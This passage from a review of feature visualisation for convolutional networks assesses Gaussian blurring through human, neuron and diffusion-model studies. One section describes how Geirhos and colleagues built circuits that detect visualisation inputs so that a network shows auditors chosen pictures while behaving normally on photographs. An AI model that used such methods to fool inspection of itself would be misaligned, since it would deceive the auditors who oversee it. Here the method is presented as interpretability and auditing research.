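*Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter, 2022) provided a more controlled test of smoothing, using brain scans with artificial lesions added. The researchers trained one network to detect square lesions with sharp edges and another to detect round lesions with soft edges, so they knew in advance which shapes and edges the visualisations should show.

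Accordingly, the first network's pictures contained rectangles with sharp edges, while the second's contained round shapes with softer edges. A third network, trained to classify people's sex from scans, gave blurrier pictures that were hard to interpret. There was no known pattern to compare them with, so it is unclear how much of the blurriness came from the network.

Eitel and colleagues then compared several regularisers by eye on one channel of the square-lesion network. They reported no result for Gaussian blur, so the study doesn't show how it compares. Total variation smoothed the picture subtly. A modified bilateral filter, which first finds pixels that differ from the median of their neighbours, smoothed it too drastically, possibly because the background was so dark. So an edge-preserving filter can remove too much detail when its settings don't suit the image.

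## Do the resulting pictures show what a unit responds to?

A picture made by activation maximisation can succeed by looking natural, by exciting the unit strongly, or by helping a person predict which other images will excite the unit. Success in one doesn't guarantee success in another. Nguyen and colleagues evolved static that excited class units very strongly but contained nothing recognisable. A photograph of a bird on a branch looks natural, but it doesn't reveal whether the unit responds to the bird.

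Blurring can make a picture look more natural while reducing the unit's response to it. Suppose a unit's response is a weighted sum of pixels, and it responds equally to stripes with periods of 16 and 4 pixels. Among pictures with the same overall contrast, the one that produces the largest response contains both patterns at equal strength. With image blurring at σ = 1, gradient ascent settles on a picture whose broad stripes are about 30 times as strong as the fine ones. At the same contrast, this picture produces 73 per cent of the maximum response. Gradient blurring, starting from a blank image, gives a picture that produces 89 per cent.

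Anyone who relied on the smoother picture would wrongly expect the unit to ignore the fine stripes. But if those stripes almost never occur in photographs, removing them from the picture does little harm to predictions about photographs, even though it lowers the unit's activation just as much. The only way to find out whether a picture helps people predict a unit's response is to test it on people.

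### Can people use the pictures?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Ten participants familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment and studied reference images for channels in GoogLeNet. For each channel, they saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The references were synthetic in some trials and real photographs in others, and some trials had none.

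Across 45 channels, participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references and 92 per cent with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

A second experiment tested 23 people, ten of them experts, on 80 channels. With a single strongly activating reference, accuracy was 64 per cent for synthetic images and 73 per cent for photographs. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, it rose to 72 per cent for synthetic images and 91 per cent for photographs. The experts did no better than the non-experts, so the difficulty with synthetic images wasn't simply due to a lack of training.

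The synthetic pictures came from the method in *Feature Visualization*, run with its published settings. That method controls noise with scaled Fourier coordinates and random transformations, so the results are evidence about optimised images in general, not about Gaussian blurring.

The test may also have favoured photographs, because participants had to make predictions about other photographs, which were taken from the extremes of each channel's range. Borowski and colleagues replied that explanations of a network are meant to show how it responds to natural images. This is reasonable, but the supposed advantage of synthetic images is that they separate things that usually occur together, and the task didn't specifically test that.

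In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether these pictures help people understand what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. In one copy the square hid the part that most affected the channel's activation, and in the other it hid a part that had little effect. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. A synthetic picture that separates a dog's eye from the rest of its face should help them choose.

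The study recruited 323 people online and assigned 50 to each of five conditions, with these results:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | about 67% |
| Photographs, alone or mixed with synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Synthetic images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Two of the researchers also took the test and found no clear advantage for synthetic images. The synthetic images again came from the method in *Feature Visualization*. The blur in the third row was meant to direct people's attention to part of a finished photograph, so it isn't evidence about blurring during gradient ascent.

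MACO and VITAL did better than the Fourier method in later human studies, but those comparisons didn't include pictures made with Gaussian blurring either. The evidence on how people use such pictures is still mostly researchers' judgements by eye, as in the 2026 study of Stable Diffusion.

### Pictures made for mouse neurons

Experiments on animals can test whether an optimised picture excites a real neuron, but nobody can backpropagate through a brain to make the picture. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) therefore trained an artificial network to imitate the neurons, then optimised pictures using that network.

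Researchers showed 5,100 photographs to each of five awake mice while recording from more than 2,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to an image. From each mouse, they selected 150 neurons that responded reliably and whose responses the networks predicted reasonably well. They used gradient ascent from random noise to produce a picture for each of these neurons. Over the following days, they showed the pictures to the mice while recording from the same neurons.

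They applied Gaussian blurring to the image after every step, not directly to the gradient, and gradually reduced the width of the blur. They cited Øygard's class pictures as the source of this technique. They also passed the gradient through a separate, very gentle filter that multiplies stripes of frequency ω by an amount proportional to ω^(−0.2). Relative to stripes with a period of 16 pixels, those with a period of 2 pixels keep 66 per cent of their strength, compared with less than 1 per cent for a Gaussian with σ = 1. Averaging the gradient over four separately trained networks reduced the noise further.

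The next table compares each neuron's response to its synthetic picture with its response to four alternatives. The first is a picture optimised for a simpler model, in which the response depends on a weighted sum of pixels. The second is a Gabor patch, a pattern of stripes that fades towards its edges, which many textbooks describe as the ideal stimulus for neurons in this area. The third is the best patch from 5,000 new photographs, cut to the same size and position as the synthetic picture, and the fourth is the full photograph containing that patch.

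| Alternative | Neurons tested | Responded more to the synthetic picture | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture from the simpler model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph patch | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Full photograph | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

In the first three comparisons, the pictures had the same average brightness and contrast, so those properties don't explain why the synthetic pictures drew stronger responses. The last three comparisons come from a single mouse.

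These results are more direct evidence about Gaussian blurring than the human experiments are, because they show that pictures made with it can strongly excite the intended neurons. The pictures also contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, so the narrowing blur left at least some fine detail. But the experiment included no pictures made without blur, so we can't tell whether blurring strengthened the neurons' responses, weakened them or had no effect.

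Walker and colleagues also found that the picture that most excites a neuron isn't necessarily the best guide to its other responses. To predict a neuron's response to each of 100 test photographs, they multiplied the picture by the photograph pixel by pixel and added up the results. The pictures from the simpler model gave better predictions, even though they excited the neurons less. This is a reason not to judge pictures by activation alone, although a person might use a picture more cleverly than this calculation does.

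### A blurred gradient against a diffusion model

Pictures optimised for a model of a neuron may depend on quirks of the model that the neuron doesn't share. *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of making such pictures. The first was gradient ascent with a Gaussian-blurred gradient, run for 1,000 steps. The second used a diffusion model trained on photographs. Like Stable Diffusion, it makes images by gradually removing noise.

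At each step, the diffusion model estimates the noise ε in the current image x_t. Subtracting it gives an estimate of the finished picture,

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε) / √ᾱ_t

where ᾱ_t is the proportion of the image's energy that comes from the picture and not from noise. The program runs x̂ through the model of the neuron and uses the gradient to steer the next step towards a stronger response. The estimate is necessary because the neuron model learned from clean photographs and may not give sensible predictions for noisy ones. A setting λ controls how hard the gradient pulls, with lower values giving more natural pictures and higher ones generally giving stronger predicted responses.

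The neurons came from area V4 of the macaque visual cortex, which responds to more complex patterns than the primary visual cortex does. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues had two designs of model for them, one built on a ResNet50 and one that uses attention to decide which part of the image matters to each neuron. They made pictures for 90 neurons with one set of models and tested them on a separate set, of either the same design or the other one. A picture that exploits one model's quirks should do poorly on the others. The average predicted responses were as follows:

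| Pictures made with | Tested on | Blurred gradient | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 design | same design | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| ResNet50 design | attention design | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention design | same design | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention design | ResNet50 design | 4.42 | 5.50 |

The first difference was not statistically significant, but the others were. When the pictures were tested on the other design, diffusion raised the predicted response by 19 per cent in one direction and 24 per cent in the other. Diffusion was also faster, taking 46 seconds per picture instead of 219.

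This comparison involves Gaussian blurring of the gradient, and it suggests that a model of natural images can produce pictures that depend less on one network's quirks. The two methods differ in almost every other respect too, so the comparison doesn't show that the blur caused the weaker results. The researchers tried other set-ups for gradient ascent and found no major differences, which makes a badly tuned baseline less likely.

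The responses are also predictions from models, not measurements from monkeys. All the models learned from the same recordings, so they may share mistakes that testing one against another can't detect.

Other researchers have also used learned image models, but not all have tested their pictures on the brain. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) used diffusion to make images for regions of the human visual cortex, and recommended future experiments to check whether the images maximise the responses there. *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) made images for groups of neurons in two macaques, using recordings from a 2015 study. *MindPilot* (2026) guides a diffusion model with EEG, which measures electrical activity at the scalp and so can't isolate a single neuron.

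Researchers can also use a live neuron's responses to guide the search for images. A 2019 experiment combined an image generator with a genetic algorithm, which kept and varied the images that made a macaque's neurons fire most. According to Neuroscience News' *These trippy images were designed by AI to super-stimulate monkey neurons*, the resulting images activated neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes a version in which one neuron's responses guided two searches at once, each with a different generator, while the monkey saw images from both in random order. These methods use no gradient through a model of the neuron, so their results don't show what blurring does. Researchers could adapt the second design to test blurring by showing the monkey pictures made with and without a blur, in random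 order, and comparing the same neuron's responses.

### A network built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Don't trust your eyes*. They altered networks so that the visualisations showed whatever the researchers chose, while the networks' behaviour on photographs hardly changed.

One method adds a small circuit to the network. Suppose a unit F responds to feathers and a unit D responds to doughnuts. The researchers train a separate classifier E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a picture produced during feature visualisation. This is easy, because such pictures start as noise and never come to resemble photographs. The circuit then calculates

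B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

where k is a number larger than any activation of D or F. Suppose D = 3, F = 8 and k = 100. For a photograph, B is 0 and C is 8, so the new unit A copies the feather unit. During feature visualisation, B is 3 and C is 0, so A copies the doughnut unit. The gradient flows only through D, and gradient ascent therefore draws a doughnut for a unit that responds to feathers in photographs.

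Geirhos and colleagues used this circuit to shuffle the visualisations of all the class units in GoogLeNet. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They also made a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter that contained the painting.

A second method, which needs no classifier, adds units that switch on only when activations exceed the levels photographs produce. Gradient ascent usually goes far beyond those levels, so the added units determine the resulting picture. In one layer of a ResNet50, this gave all 512 channels nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy.

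### Could a regulariser prevent this?

When the researchers switched off all the random transformations in their visualisation method, the pictures changed substantially, but the classifier detected them just as accurately. The researchers didn't test Gaussian blurring. The same classifier might well detect blurred pictures, because they would still look very different from photographs for much of the run. Someone who knew about the blur could also train a new classifier on blurred pictures.

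The silent units are easier to avoid, at least in principle. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a visualisation method could do so by stopping before the activation exceeds a chosen threshold. A strong blur also limits activation, so it might sometimes avoid them by accident. But whoever built the network could then lower the level at which the silent units switch on. The researchers did something similar for a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples, and its accuracy fell by only 0.14 percentage points.

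The strictest regulariser, which allows only real photographs, would defeat both methods as described, but it would also rule out synthesis. According to *Don't trust your eyes*, other researchers have also shown that one can manipulate which photographs activate a unit most.

The attacks matter less in practice if most developers have no reason to deceive anyone, but they still matter to an outside auditor who has to inspect a network without trusting its developer. Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether ordinary networks have a milder version of the same problem, in which visualisations and photographs take different paths through the network.

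### Do ordinary networks treat the pictures like photographs?

To find out, they ran photographs and synthetic pictures of the same class through an unaltered GoogLeNet and compared the activations in each layer. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class typically score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic pictures scored close to 0, so a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

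The test used pictures made with the method in *Feature Visualization* and covered ten classes, so it is evidence about one kind of optimised image. Gaussian blurring could plausibly change the result in the early layers, which respond to edges and fine patterns, but the researchers didn't try it. A picture with a low score may still be useful. For example, a picture packed with cats' eyes may activate the early layers very differently from a photograph of one cat and still correctly show that the unit responds to cats' eyes.

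### What the peak of a function reveals

The last part of the argument is mathematical. Feature visualisation looks for the inputs that give a unit its highest activation, and sometimes its lowest. Knowing these inputs tells us little about those that produce activations in between.

Suppose two units each take a single input x between 0 and 1, with a minimum response of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. The first unit's response might stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rise steadily to 1, while the second's might rise steadily to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stay there. Both units fit the same visualisation, but at x = 0.5 the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Any single prediction for that input will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

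Geirhos and colleagues proved that the same problem arises for neural networks in general, even under strong assumptions, such as that the response never falls as the input rises. A regulariser can't remove the problem, because making a picture smoother or more natural doesn't rule out other functions with the same peak. Reliable predictions require knowing more about the unit.

If we know that a unit is linear, however, a regulariser can help. With pixel values limited to a fixed range, plain ascent eventually pushes every pixel to one end of the range, so a weight of 0.1 and a weight of 5 both produce a white pixel. Subtracting the penalty λ‖x‖² instead gives the picture x = w/(2λ), where w is the list of weights, which shows the weights in their correct proportions as long as the pixel values stay within the range. Gaussian image blurring distorts those proportions by a known factor, H/(1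 − H), at each frequency. Dividing by this factor would in principle recover the unit's filter, except for its average colour and any detail too faint to measure. This works only for the first layer, because deeper units aren't linear.

The theorem describes the worst case, and the human experiments suggest that trained networks usually behave better. Participants in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues chose correctly 82 per cent of the time, and 36 of the 45 channels were selected at random, so a few lucky choices of channel are unlikely to explain the result. Geirhos and colleagues reply that a viewer still cannot know in advance which units will be misleading.

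The researchers looked for a clue in human data on 84 units from a later study by Zimmermann and two colleagues. If simpler functions are easier to interpret, people should do better on units whose gradient keeps pointing in roughly the same direction during the ascent. The first steps showed a modest effect of this kind, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the change in direction and people's accuracy. The correlation weakened over the full 512 steps, and a second measure of straightness showed no relationship, so they called the evidence very preliminary.

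They advise using feature visualisation to form ideas about a unit but not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods, including real photographs. One way to check a picture made with a Gaussian blur is to add the suspected pattern to photographs, or remove it, and measure whether the unit's activation changes as expected.
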